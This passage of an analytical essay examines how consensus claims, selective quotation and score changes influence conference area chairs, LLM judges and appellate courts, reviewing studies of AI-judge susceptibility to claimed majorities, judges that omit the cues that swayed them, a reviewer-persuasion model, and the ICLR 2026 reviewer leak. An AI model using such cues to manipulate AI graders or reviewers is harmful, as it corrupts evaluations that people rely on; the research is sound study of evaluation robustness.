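A few sceptical chairs don't solve the problem. Suppose a share h of chairs infer nothing from silence and still expect 1.5 endorsements, the average of none, one, two and three, while the rest take silence to mean none. Chairs then credit silent authors with 1.5h endorsements on average. Authors with one endorsement do better to hide it if h is more than two-thirds, and authors with none benefit from silence if any chairs are credulous.

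### How weak praise can dilute strong praise

Authors can also quote too much. "The Presenter's Paradox" (Weaver, Garcia and Schwarz, 2012) argues that presenters tend to think each favourable item adds to the total, while evaluators tend to average the items, so mildly favourable information dilutes highly favourable information. In one of its studies, presenters spent extra money to make a bundle of products look more valuable, but evaluators saw it as less valuable.

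Suppose a chair would rate the strongest supporter's praise an 8 and the praise from each of the other two a 6. A chair who averages would come away with an 8 after reading only the first quotation, but a 6.67 after reading all three, so the authors would do better to quote only the strongest supporter. Because a claim of consensus needs more than one supporter, they might also mention the three recommendations in passing.

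That advice works better on a hurried chair than a sceptical one, who would wonder why the authors quoted only one of three supporters. It also assumes that chairs respond as the evaluators in those studies did. A chair who can already see both 6s may not think less of the paper after reading the lukewarm remarks that go with them.

### Telling AI judges what other people think

In several experiments, researchers told LLM judges what others think of an answer and measured whether the verdict changed. None of these experiments gave the judge one-sided extracts from a real set of reviews, so they test consensus claims but not selective quotation.

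In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had AI models answer questions, read six responses attributed to named people, and answer again. The six responses were all correct, all wrong or evenly split. Judges then rated each final answer twice on a scale of 1 to 5, once without the six responses and once with them. Because the answer was the same both times, any consistent difference came from the judge.

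On questions about common misconceptions, Mistral-7B gave higher ratings when all six people were right and lower ratings when all six were wrong. Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-4o and GPT-5.4-mini did the opposite, and Qwen2.5-7B's ratings hardly changed. On two other sets of questions, which the GPT models didn't judge, Qwen2.5-7B's ratings moved in the same direction as Mistral-7B's.

The measure can't show whether Mistral-7B follows the crowd and the other models resist it, because it doesn't account for whether the answer agreed with the crowd. Suppose all six people are wrong and the judge lowers its rating of the answer. The judge has moved towards the crowd if the answer was right, but away from it if the answer repeated the crowd's mistake. The result does show that an author who doesn't know which model is judging can't predict how a report of other people's opinions will affect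 the rating.

The six responses also swayed the models that wrote the answers. On the misconception questions, the models endorsed a particular false claim an estimated 14.2% of the time with no responses to read, 32.6% when all six people made that claim, and 9.0% when all six were right. A false consensus can therefore mislead the raters as well as the judge.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, added short notes to answers without changing the answers themselves. The judge scored each answer from 1 to 10, under instructions to be strict. These are the mean scores from one judge, Llama-3.1-8B, on 4,500 questions:

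| Note added to the answer | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 5.84 |
| Most reviewers rated the answer well | 5.38 |
| Most reviewers rated the answer badly | 4.28 |
| The author had carefully revised the answer | 6.61 |

Even the note about a favourable majority lowered the mean, by 0.46 points. It fell on all nine sets of questions, by between 0.18 and 0.78 points. The note about careful revision raised the mean by 0.77 points, so the judge wasn't penalising notes in general.

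The judge did respond to what the majority supposedly thought, as an unfavourable note lowered the score by 1.10 points more than a favourable one. Mentioning reviewers at all seems to have lowered the score by about a point, and their opinion then raised or lowered it by 0.55. These estimates assume that praise and criticism have equal and opposite effects, which may not be true. The judge may have treated any mention of reviewers as an attempt to influence it, but the scores can't confirm this.

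Xu, Li and colleagues tested seven judges, but their summary doesn't show whether the other six also mark down popular answers. On average, favourable cues slightly raised scores for all seven, but that average covers only the five kinds of cue that raised scores and leaves out favourable majorities.

Three graduate students compared 250 answers with and without a note about reviewers, and on average rated the two versions equally good. Xu, Li and colleagues take this as evidence that the model's reaction was a bias rather than a reasonable use of information. But the students judged both versions together and could see that the answers were identical. An area chair sees only one version of a paper's record and might be easier to sway.

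### Newer judges and claimed majorities

The latest general-purpose models are much harder to sway. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers to each of 439 questions. They then added a sentence claiming that 60, 70, 80 or 90% of people preferred the worse answer. Because a model's verdict sometimes changes for no reason, they subtracted the share of verdicts that changed after simply repeating the original question.

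They also tested eight typed decision models, including Perplexity Decider and Clef. These models return a probability for each option without writing any text.

| Judge | Verdicts changed per 100, beyond chance |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 |
| Perplexity Decider | 26 |
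| Clef | 27 |

Lukassen and colleagues call a judge biased only if they can be confident that a cue changes more than 5 verdicts in 100. By that standard, claimed majorities biased none of the five LLM judges from 2026 but five of the eight decision models. In one explanation, Claude Sonnet 5.5 dismissed the claimed majority because "Popularity is not a measure of accuracy".

Perplexity Decider and Clef are both built on Qwen3.8-27B, yet they changed more than four times as many verdicts as Qwen3.8-27B did. Unlike them, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a short explanation before each verdict, which may help a judge resist persuasion. But the two decision models also had different training and received their questions in a different form, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

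Every claim in this test supported the worse answer, so following a claim always counted as a mistake. But a real majority is often good evidence, and a judge that ignored every report of one would sometimes do worse. The test doesn't show whether the newest models can tell a credible report from an unsupported one.

### When a consensus claim helps and when it backfires

A persuader gains most from a consensus claim when the judge is nearly undecided, hasn't seen the ratings and can't easily check them. When Lukassen and colleagues pooled most of their tests, they found that decision models changed 30% of the verdicts they had given with less than 60% confidence, compared with 3% of those given with more than 90%. These figures cover several kinds of irrelevant cue, not just claimed majorities, but they suggest that claiming a majority works best when the paper is borderline. A claimed majority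 of 90% also swayed the decision models more than one of 60%. The percentage may partly act as a numerical anchor.

A claim of consensus can shift a judge's probability without changing its verdict. The typical decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts with a claimed majority. This shift hardly matters if the judge makes the final choice, but it does matter if someone averages the judge's probabilities with other ratings.

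A claim of consensus should not sway a judge who already has the ratings and treats them sensibly. An area chair looking at 3, 6, 6 and 8 learns nothing from being told that three of four reviewers recommend acceptance. Authors may still repeat the claim, hoping the chair will count the same ratings twice.

A claim of consensus seems more likely to backfire when it appears to come from the author. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) put such claims inside wrong solutions to mathematics problems, and found that appeals to majority opinion raised scores less reliably than appeals to the judge's own consistency. Xu, Li and colleagues also put their favourable note inside the answer. Lukassen and colleagues placed their claim after both answers, where it could pass for information from whoever was running the comparison, and none of their 15 judges moved away from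 the claimed majority overall. The studies differ in other ways, including their models and whether the judge gave a score or made a choice, so the source of the claim is only one possible explanation. If that explanation is right, authors would do better to have a reviewer mention the consensus than to mention it themselves.

An opponent of the paper may gain more from the same strategy. An unfavourable majority affected Llama-3.1-8B more than three times as strongly as a favourable one. In the running example, the critical reviewer could truthfully tell the chair that half of the reviewers doubt the proof, without mentioning that one of those doubters still recommends acceptance.

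Selective quotation is also risky because the quoted reviewer may find out. The reviewer whose sentence the authors cut in half could explain the doubt more forcefully and lower the score from 6 to 5, bringing the mean down to 5.5. This is less likely if the authors write to the area chair privately, as ICLR allows.

### Making omissions visible

A conference could require each quotation to link to its source and display the surrounding paragraph beside it. The chair would then see the words "but I share the doubt about the proof" without searching for them. Links make a quotation's context easy to check, but they don't reveal a critical comment that the authors never quote from. Verified quotations in AI debate experiments have the same limitation, because debaters can't invent quotations but can still choose which ones to present.

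Requiring authors to quote the strongest objection a reviewer raised to their paper would deal with omissions more directly, much as courts require lawyers to cite authority against their own side. The disclosure argument assumes that the judge notices what has been left out, which a hurried judge doesn't. A form with a box for the objection would fix this, because the chair could easily notice an empty box without having to remember what an honest letter should contain.

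Authors could get around the rule by choosing a weak objection and answering it well, so the critical reviewer should choose the objection, or at least confirm that the authors have stated it fairly. The conference could then ask the other reviewers whether they share the objection. In the running example, this would reveal the second reviewer's doubt.

Judges can protect themselves by forming an opinion before they hear what others think. Guerra and colleagues suggest that an LLM judge could rate an answer blind, then report whether seeing the other responses changes the rating. An area chair could write a sentence about the main objection before opening the authors' letter. But a blind opinion can still be a poor one. The four open models in that study separated right answers from wrong ones less clearly without the correct answer to compare with (average ratings of 3.91 and 2.32) than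 with it (4.90 and 1.60).

An AI judge's written reasons are a poor guide to whether a consensus claim influenced its verdict. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) describes judges that favoured responses labelled with a recent date or a human author, but almost never mentioned the label in their reasons. On one set of questions, four of the six judges never acknowledged the date. The study didn't test consensus claims, but judges could easily leave those out of their reasons too. A conference can check for influence by running the judge again without the claim and comparing the two verdicts.

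## Changing the ratings before the judge sees them

A chair knows that a letter from the authors is one-sided and can discount it. If the authors instead persuade a reviewer to raise a score, the chair sees the new score as that reviewer's own opinion. This works especially well on a hurried chair, who relies almost entirely on the mean in the weighting model.

The change may also be hard to notice. Kargaran and colleagues explain that OpenReview, the website that hosts ICLR's reviews, keeps old versions of a review but displays only the latest. A chair who first looks at the paper in the running example late in the process may see ratings of 5, 6, 6 and 8 and not realise that the 5 was once a 3.

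### Which rater to approach

If any of the four reviewers raised their rating one step, this paper's mean would rise above 6, so the authors should concentrate on the reviewer most likely to do so, usually the critic. In ICLR's 2025 records, Arbuzov and colleagues found that reviewers raised half of the ratings that were more than 2.5 points below the paper's other ratings. Across all papers that weren't withdrawn, reviewers raised 30% of ratings and lowered 1.5%. This paper's critic gave it a 3, about 3.7 points below the average of the other three ratings.

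An opponent of the paper has a harder time changing the ratings, because reviewers lowered only about one in twenty of those that were at least 2.5 points above the others, as the 8 is here. But with a mean of 5.75, the opponent may only need the ratings to stay the same.

The critic in the running example may be harder to persuade than most, because someone who has found a gap in a proof presumably wants it filled. Authors who can't fill it could try to persuade the lukewarm supporters instead. The most common score changes at ICLR in 2024 and 2025 were, in order, from 5 to 6, from 6 to 8 and from 3 to 5. If one supporter goes from 6 to 8 because of a new experiment, the mean rises to 6.25, and a deferential chair may accept the paper even though nobody has answered the objection.

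Score changes also tend to happen where they matter most. *From peer review nuances to best practices* (2026) found that 65.6% of half-point changes were between 2.5 and 3.0 or between 3.0 and 3.5, where a shift can put a paper in a different recommendation tier. Some of this clustering is inevitable because many papers start with middling scores.

### Evidence, conformity and intimidation

Suppose the critic raises the 3 to a 5. The authors may have shown that the disputed step follows from an earlier result, which is persuasion by *evidence*. The critic may have seen the 6, 6 and 8 and felt uncomfortable scoring so much lower, which is *conformity*. Or somebody may have learned the critic's name and threatened them, which is *intimidation*. A bribe, like a threat, gives the critic a reason to change the score that has nothing to do with the paper.

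When a reviewer changes a rating because of evidence, the rating should become more accurate. If the reviewer changes it to conform, the new 5 partly repeats the other three reviewers' opinions, so the effective number of independent ratings falls. A rating changed under threat reflects the threat rather than the paper. The judge sees a 5 in every case, and the simplest way to tell them apart is to ask the reviewer what changed, because a reviewer persuaded by evidence can point to it.

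Reviews contain arguments as well as scores, so when reviewers change their ratings after reading one another's reviews, it is easy to confuse a response to evidence with conformity. A supporter who reads about the gap in the proof, checks it and drops from 6 to 3 is responding to evidence, even though the new rating is closer to a colleague's.

Conformity doesn't help the authors if everyone conforms equally. Suppose each reviewer moves a fraction c of the way from their own rating, r, to the mean, m:

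new rating = r + c(m − r)

The distances from a mean always add up to zero, so the mean stays the same and only the spread shrinks. If c is one half, the ratings become 4.375, 5.875, 5.875 and 6.875, which still average 5.75. But if only the critic moves halfway toward the mean, the average rises to 6.09. Authors therefore gain by reminding the critic of the other reviews, but have no reason to remind the strongest supporter.

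Conferences differ in how one-sided the score changes are. At ACL 2018, reviewers raised 245 scores and lowered 248, according to *Does My Rebuttal Matter?*, and the average stayed at 3.17. At ICLR, the average paper rose from 4.86 to 5.14 in 2024 and from 4.78 to 5.15 in 2025. Scores at ICLR may mostly go up because authors can keep replying to reviewers in public for weeks, but the two conferences differ in too many ways to be sure.

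### What rebuttal records show

Most reviewers keep their scores, as 87% did at ACL 2018. There, 49.8% of papers with at least one raised score were accepted, compared with 22.8% of papers whose scores stayed the same and 7.2% of those with at least one lowered score.

To find out what makes reviewers change their scores, *Does My Rebuttal Matter?* fitted a model that predicted whether each reviewer would raise, lower or keep a score. The table gives the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that here weights the three outcomes equally.

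| Information used | All papers | Borderline papers |
|---|---|---|
| None (always predict "keep") | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The authors' reply | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Reviewers' scores | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.52 |

Once the model had the scores, the authors' reply added very little, though it added about twice as much for borderline papers.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the authors. The model had the exact scores, but its measure of how convincing a reply was came from software trained on arguments from web debate forums. If that measure is poor, it will predict poorly even if the replies do persuade people. The model was also trained on only 80 raised scores and 60 lowered ones.

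Gao, Eger and colleagues called the influence of other reviewers "peer pressure" in the paper, and later clarified in *Additional Notes* that the term covers both the ideas in other people's reviews and the wish to match their scores. They say their data cannot separate the two, and suggest doing so by showing one group of reviewers only the others' scores and another group only the comments.

ICLR's records are much larger. Kargaran and colleagues found that 81% of scores stayed the same and 17% rose in 2024, while 75% stayed the same and 23% rose in 2025. The average disagreement between two reviewers of the same paper fell by 10% in 2024 and 9% in 2025. It fell by 41% and 48% for papers accepted as talks, the most selective category, but by only 6 to 7% for rejected papers. Reviewers may have come to agree on the best papers because the authors had answered their doubts. Some may also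 have raised a score once acceptance looked certain. Arbuzov and colleagues point out that the records don't show whether a change influenced the decision or followed it.

Kargaran and colleagues also fitted a model of score changes. A positive coefficient means the feature made an outcome more likely, and the figure after ± is the standard deviation over ten runs.

| Feature | Score raised | Score lowered | Score kept |
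|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own first score | −1.01 ± 0.03 | 0.92 ± 0.04 | 0.08 ± 0.02 |
| Average of the other reviewers' first scores | 0.55 ± 0.01 | −0.56 ± 0.03 | 0.01 ± 0.02 |
| Evidence-backed clarification | 0.23 ± 0.10 | −0.03 ± 0.12 | −0.20 ± 0.09 |
| Generic or vague defence | −0.29 ± 0.15 | 0.03 ± 0.17 | 0.26 ± 0.12 |

In this kind of model, raising e to the difference between two outcomes' coefficients gives the factor by which a one-unit rise in a feature multiplies the odds of one outcome over the other. For the other reviewers' average, that factor is e^(0.55 − 0.01), or about 1.7, for a reviewer raising the score rather than keeping it. It is 1.5 for evidence-backed clarification and 0.6 for a vague defence. The features share a common scale, so on this comparison the quality of the reply seems to matter nearly as much as the other reviewers' opinions.

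The figures for replies are much less certain, and the spread between the ten runs probably understates the true error because the runs reused the same papers. Replies that agreed or disagreed without giving reasons also went with higher scores (0.19 ± 0.09). Such replies are unlikely to persuade reviewers, so it is probably the case that authors reply briefly when the reviewer already favors the paper and that the model attributes the higher score to the reply.

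Many reviewers changed their scores, mostly upwards, within an hour of ICLR releasing the reviews, when few authors could have written a reply. This timing suggests that these reviewers were influenced by other reviewers rather than by the authors.

Louis and colleagues asked how well they could predict score changes before any rebuttal. They measured this by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen score that later rose higher than a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. For 6,705 cases in which authors and reviewers had engaged with each other, the initial reviews alone gave an AUC of 0.747, and adding their exchange raised it to 0.804.

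Much of the change in scores could therefore be predicted before the authors responded. The rebuttal can still matter. The initial review may show that its objections are easy to answer, in which case the score rises because the authors answer them. The increase to 0.804 isn't a clean measure of the authors' influence, since the exchange includes the reviewer's own messages, and a reviewer who writes "this resolves my concern" has practically said that the score will rise. The features of the exchange that were most consistent across models and years were mostly ways for a rebuttal to fail, so authors may find it easier to lose a reviewer they could have persuaded than to win over a hostile one.

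### What experiments add

*Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* describes a randomised trial of persuasion by evidence. Experimenters asked 108 researchers to review an invented paper. One group saw its main result as an animated graph that ended with an improvement of more than 33%. The other saw a frozen frame with an improvement of less than 2%, and scored the paper's evaluation lower. The experimenters then blamed a technical fault, showed this second group the full animation and let them revise their scores.

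The revised scores were indistinguishable from those of reviewers who had seen the animation from the start, so there was no sign that reviewers clung to their first scores. This is encouraging for authors with clear evidence. But reviewers in the trial had less to lose by changing their minds than a critic who has told three colleagues that a proof is broken, because a computer was at fault and no reviewer had to admit to misreading anything.

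The same paper cites another experiment, by Teplitskiy and colleagues, in which 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented reviewers. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments in real grant competitions, with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. The evaluators scored a project, then saw scores that the experimenters had made higher or lower than their own. They lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also focused more on finding weaknesses, while those who saw similar or higher scores wrote more about things like confidence in their own judgment.

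A much larger trial, *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020), found no herding. It used 1,544 papers at ICML 2020 that looked borderline and had divided their reviewers. For a random half, the organisers asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion and later invited the least favourable to join in. For the rest, they reversed the order. If the first speaker swayed the others, the first group of papers should have done better.

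The requests worked well enough to test this, since the reviewers who opened discussions had given an average score of 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second, on a scale of 1 to 6. ICML accepted 21% of the papers in the first group and 25% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 percentage points in favour of the second group to 1 point in favour of the first. So a persuader gains little, if anything, by getting a friendly reviewer to speak first.

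These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lane and colleagues varied which scores people saw. In the ICML trial, reviewers in both groups could read all the reviews, and only the order of speaking differed. Scores converged in both groups, with the standard deviation falling by 0.23 in one and 0.21 in the other. The trial therefore leaves open whether reviewers conform to scores they have read. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues conclude in *Effect of Positive vs Negative Reviewer-Led Discussion on Herding and Acceptance Rates*, a summary for the Peer Review Congress, that "no specific measures to counteract herding are needed". That conclusion is too broad, because the trial tested only one way herding could arise.

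The studies disagree about direction. At ICML, discussion changed the average score by only 0.01, but it should have lowered the average if harsh scores had more influence than kind ones everywhere. Favourable reviewers who opened a discussion lowered their scores by 0.10 on average, and unfavourable ones raised theirs by 0.20. The unfavourable reviewers started further from the mean, so each group covered roughly a fifth to a quarter of the distance to it. At ICLR, score changes were overwhelmingly upward.

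One plausible explanation is that it matters who else takes part. The grant evaluators saw scores without hearing from the applicants, ICML's reviewers argued among themselves after reading the authors' reply, and ICLR's reviewers hear from authors throughout the public discussion. If so, an opponent of a paper would do better to try to persuade the raters when the authors can't answer, as in ICLR's private discussion period.

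Reviewers' scores converging, up or down, doesn't show that the reviewers have found the right answer. Arbuzov and colleagues note that in the NeurIPS experiment that sent papers to two committees, the correlation between the committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 afterwards. If discussion had mainly corrected mistakes, the two committees' scores should have moved closer together.

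### A program that models the reviewer

*Dancing in Chains* (He, Lyu and Fung, 2026) introduces RebuttalAgent, a small language model trained to help authors persuade reviewers. It first infers the reviewer's overall stance, attitude, main concern and expertise, and classifies the comment being answered. It then writes a strategy, and finally a reply based on relevant passages from the submitted paper.

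Most of the evidence that this works comes from another model, which He and colleagues trained to grade replies from 0 to 10. It gave RebuttalAgent an average of 9.42, compared with 9.21 for OpenAI's o3 and 7.96 for the model RebuttalAgent was built on. A version trained without the analysis of the reviewer scored 9.04, so that step appears to help, at least by this grader's scores.

Human graders agreed with the ranking. Three experienced reviewers graded replies to 100 comments without knowing which system had written each reply, and gave RebuttalAgent 9.57, o3 9.26 and the original model 8.50. But these graders were judging replies to someone else's criticism, so they had no score of their own to defend. They also had no co-reviewers to agree with, and nothing depended on their grades.

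In these tests, no reviewer changed a real score and no chair made a decision. The closest link to real outcomes is the automated grader's training, which treated authors' replies as good examples if the reviewer later raised the score. Other reviewers' scores strongly predict such rises, so some of those replies probably deserved little credit. Reviewers often ask for new experiments, which a well-worded reply can't replace, but He and colleagues left out those comments so that the model wouldn't invent results.

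A program like this could still help an honest author find the passage that answers a reviewer's real worry, but it could also help an author who has no answer find the supporter who is easiest to please.

### The ICLR 2026 leak

Reviewers at most conferences are anonymous, which protects them from authors who want to reward or punish them. That protection failed in November 2025, during ICLR's discussion period.

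On the morning of November 27, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview that revealed the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but by then someone had collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and was circulating them online. ICLR soon heard of authors and reviewers trying to collude. Its investigation also found people who were neither authors nor reviewers harassing, intimidating and trying to bribe reviewers. ICLR later wrote in a retrospective that reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores.

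That afternoon ICLR stopped reviewers from editing their reviews. Early the next morning, its staff found that someone had posted public comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. The staff deleted the comments and closed public commenting. By that night ICLR had restored every review and score to its state at the start of the discussion, and had given every paper a new area chair.

ICLR had reports that people might have known of the bug since November 11, so it couldn't tell which changes since then were honest. It considered starting again with new reviewers, but decided this would take too much work and disrupt other conferences. Instead, it restored the scores, which undid any changes the bribes and threats had caused, and replaced the chairs, so nobody with the leaked list knew whom to approach next.

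The reset also hurt honest authors. If the critic in the running example had raised the 3 to a 5 because the authors had repaired the proof, the reset changed it back to a 3 and lowered the mean from 6.25 to 5.75. To protect such authors, ICLR asked the thousands of new chairs to read the existing discussion and work out how it would have ended, which in effect meant deferring less to the scores in front of them. It gave them until January 6, put them in groups of three to consult on hard cases, and offered to recruit emergency chairs for anyone overloaded.

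ICLR later reported that the overall relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to that in earlier years, and took this as a sign that its approach had worked. The similarity is evidence against some serious failures, such as the new chairs ignoring the reviews or deciding at random, because high scores would then have predicted acceptance less well than usual.

But the same pattern could arise even if chairs accepted many of the wrong papers. Suppose ICLR normally accepts half the papers with a certain average. Choosing any half of them, even at random, would leave the acceptance rate at that average unchanged. Chairs who followed the restored scores and ignored every good rebuttal would also have produced a strong relationship between scores and acceptance. That could affect many papers. Kargaran and colleagues found that in 2024 and 2025, nearly a fifth of the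 papers in the top 30% before rebuttal had dropped out of it afterwards.

The pattern also doesn't show how many reviewers gave in to pressure, because the public ratings for 2026 are the restored ones, which exclude any scores that reviewers changed under threat. ICLR banned the community members who took part, and it rejected their papers, but it didn't publish a count of affected reviews.

The same leak did far less harm at ACL Rolling Review. Its *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) reports that nearly all of its reviews were already final, so the leak could have improperly influenced only a few late ones. At ICLR, reviewers could still edit their scores, so people who wanted to change them had much more to gain.

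### Protecting the ratings

*Does My Rebuttal Matter?* proposes that conferences keep reviewers from seeing one another's reviews. Reviewers would update their scores only in response to the authors, and the area chair would weigh the conflicting opinions. This would prevent conformity but also stop reviewers from learning from one another. In the running example, the three supporters would never hear about the gap unless the authors brought it up. Showing reviewers the other reviews without the scores would be a reasonable compromise, though nobody seems to have tested it.

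An easier safeguard is to show the chair each reviewer's first and last scores side by side, with the reason for any change. A chair who sees that a reviewer raised a 6 to an 8 because of a new experiment will at least know that the change has nothing to do with the proof.

NeurIPS went further in its 2026 pilot and had area chairs take a position before the authors could persuade anyone. Chairs wrote their first meta-reviews between July 13 and 22, and authors then had until July 27 to reply, according to the timeline NeurIPS gave its reviewers. A chair could signal that the paper was likely to be accepted, that it was likely to be rejected unless the reviewers had badly misread it, or, most commonly, which concerns the authors had to resolve.

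For the paper rated 3, 6, 6 and 8, the chair would presumably list the gap in the proof. The authors would then gain much less by persuading a lukewarm supporter to raise a 6 to an 8, because the chair would have said publicly that the decision depends on that gap. NeurIPS also told chairs to warn authors whose papers are heading for rejection that pointing out further strengths won't help if the reviewers' deep concerns are true.

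The pilot has risks of its own, and NeurIPS has not yet reported how it went. NeurIPS instructs reviewers to read the chair's first assessment at the start of the discussion, so they may now conform to the chair as well as to one another. If they later agree with the chair, they may only be repeating that assessment. NeurIPS also describes the first assessment as effectively a promise to authors that they needn't worry about concerns the chair hasn't listed. If a hurried chair sees three favourable scores and doesn't list the gap in the proof, the authors have no reason to repair it.

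## Appellate courts: deferring to and counting earlier judges

An appeals judge reviews one lower court's decision, usually with that court's reasons attached, rather than an averaged rating. But appeals judges face some of the same temptations as area chairs, because they are also short of time and other judges have often already answered the same question.

In the US federal system, most cases start in a district court, where a single judge, sometimes with a jury, hears the evidence. The loser can appeal to one of 12 regional courts of appeals, known as circuits, where a panel of three judges normally decides. A circuit's published rulings bind its own later panels and the district courts below it, but other circuits can disagree. The Supreme Court hears very few cases, so the circuit's decision is usually final.

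An appeals court may side with earlier judges because the law requires it to accept a trial court's findings, because it habitually affirms, or because many other courts have taken the same view. Only the last two reasons could be called shortcuts, and only the last involves counting votes.

### Standards of review

A *standard of review* sets how wrong a lower court must be before an appeals court can overturn its decision. Appeals courts usually review questions of law, such as what a statute means, *de novo* ("afresh"), giving the lower court's answer no formal weight. They review a trial judge's findings of fact for *clear error*, so a plausible finding stands even if the appeals judges would have found otherwise. They review judgment calls, such as whether to allow a late witness, for *abuse of discretion* and overturn only those outside the reasonable range.

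Suppose a trial judge believes a witness who says the traffic light was red. The appeals judges read the transcript and slightly doubt the witness, but under clear error review they must accept the finding. The law assigns that decision to the judge who watched the witness testify, so their deference isn't a mental shortcut. They would have to accept the finding however long they spent on the transcript. It would be a shortcut to defer in the same way to the trial judge's reading of a statute, because appeals judges are required to decide that question afresh.

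The line between law and fact is often unclear, and advocates can exploit that. *Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) points out that federal rules require the party bringing an appeal to state the standard of review for each issue. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, used to review mixed questions of law and fact afresh, but in the mid-2000s it began choosing between fresh review and clear-error review, depending on the question. If the issue is whether a driver was careless, the side that lost at trial will call it a question about what the law demands of drivers, and the side that won will call it a finding about what this driver did. The result of that argument affects how much weight the trial judge's answer gets, without showing whether the answer was right.

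### A flood of immigration appeals

Several American appeals judges have suspected that heavy caseloads make their courts defer to lower courts more than the law requires. Ruggero Aldisert warned that courts affirm some decisions because a reversal takes a longer, better-researched opinion. Patricia Wald thought that time pressure led courts to reject too many arguments for not having been properly raised earlier. Such rejections tend to help whoever won in the lower court.

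Reversal rates had fallen over several decades as caseloads grew, but this was weak evidence because the extra appeals might have been worse ones. Huang found a better test in a sudden rise in immigration appeals. In 2002 the US Justice Department began clearing a backlog of about 56,000 immigration cases. Its appeals board doubled its output and upheld more deportations, and many more of the people who lost appealed to the federal courts. Their cases went directly to the circuit courts, mostly to the Second Circuit and the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its neighbours. Caseloads in those two circuits rose by more than 40%, while the others were barely affected.

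Huang studied ordinary civil appeals, such as disputes about contracts, employment and copyright, rather than the immigration cases. The surge had no obvious way to affect these appeals except by taking up the courts' time. Huang counted a decision as a reversal if it undid any part of the lower court's ruling or sent the case back. From 1999 to 2001, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%. Huang estimated that three years into the surge, it had lowered both rates by about four percentage points. Rates in the other circuits stayed roughly flat.

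The fall remained when Huang excluded people without lawyers, and when he also excluded cases involving the federal government, whose own lawyers were busy with the immigration appeals. Another check came from an earlier crisis in the Second Circuit, where five of the 13 judgeships were vacant by 1998. The court's reversals fell as vacancies built up and rose again after new judges filled four of the seats. Politics is an unlikely explanation, because the departures and the appointments both made the court more Democratic, while reversals first fell and then rose.

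This is better evidence about time pressure than anything in the conference records, because the extra work came from outside the courts and affected only some of them. It is weaker evidence about how judges were thinking, because Huang's data didn't identify individual judges or separate questions of law from questions of fact. The busy courts may have relied more on staff attorneys, heard less oral argument, or put off the hardest appeals. Because only two circuits had the surge, the size of the effect is also less certain than the standard errors indicate, and Huang warns against applying it to other surges.

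The extra affirmances were not necessarily mistakes. An appeals court's main advantage over a trial judge is more time to think. In the weighting model, if the trial judge and the appeals judge each have an error of 1, their views deserve equal weight. If haste raises the appeals judge's error to 1.5, the trial judge's view deserves a weight of 0.69. Huang similarly suggests that forcing an overloaded court to intervene more often could introduce errors instead of correcting them. Either way, a crowded court benefits the side that won at trial. Litigants don't seem to have noticed the change, since civil appeals in the two circuits continued the same gradual decline as elsewhere.

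### Should a judge learn from colleagues' votes?

Each judge on a three-judge panel also knows what the other two think. *The Votes of Other Judges* (Posner and Vermeule, 2016) contrasts two ways of voting. A judge can consider only the legal sources and the lawyers' arguments, as if sitting alone, or can also treat colleagues' votes as information, since those colleagues have studied the same sources and heard the same arguments.

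Suppose a judge is 60% sure that a lease favours the tenant, and two colleagues, who each get such questions right 70% of the time, independently conclude that it favours the landlord. Each of their votes multiplies the odds for the landlord by 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Together they change the judge's odds from 1.5 to 1 for the tenant to 3.6 to 1 for the landlord, a probability of 78%. The judge would need to have been about 84% sure at the start to still think the tenant is more likely to be right.

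Yet changing the vote wouldn't change the result, because the landlord already has two of the three votes. It would only change the decision from 2–1 to 3–0, making the panel look more certain to later courts than it was. A judge in this position can reasonably admit that the other two are probably right and still publish the doubts.

Colleagues' votes matter more when judges must decide whether a text is ambiguous. American courts resolve some ambiguities in criminal statutes in the defendant's favour. Suppose one judge is confident that a statute covers what the defendant did, and an equally able colleague is confident that it doesn't. The first judge may still think their own reading is better, but take the disagreement as a sign that the statute is ambiguous and vote for the defendant.

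When Posner and Vermeule first sketched this idea, the law professor William Baude objected in *Does judicial disagreement imply ambiguity?*, published in The Volokh Conspiracy, that other judges' votes are informative only to a judge who shares relevant parts of their approach to interpretation. A judge who goes strictly by a statute's wording learns little about it from a colleague who mostly asked what the drafters were trying to achieve. The lease calculation would also count one opinion twice if the landlord's two supporters had reached their view together.

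### One circuit against the rest

Advocates count courts as well as judges. A lawyer can cite a long list of circuits that agree with them and dismiss a contrary ruling as an outlier, as authors do with a single hostile review. A recent dispute about a deadline shows how much evidence such a list can provide.

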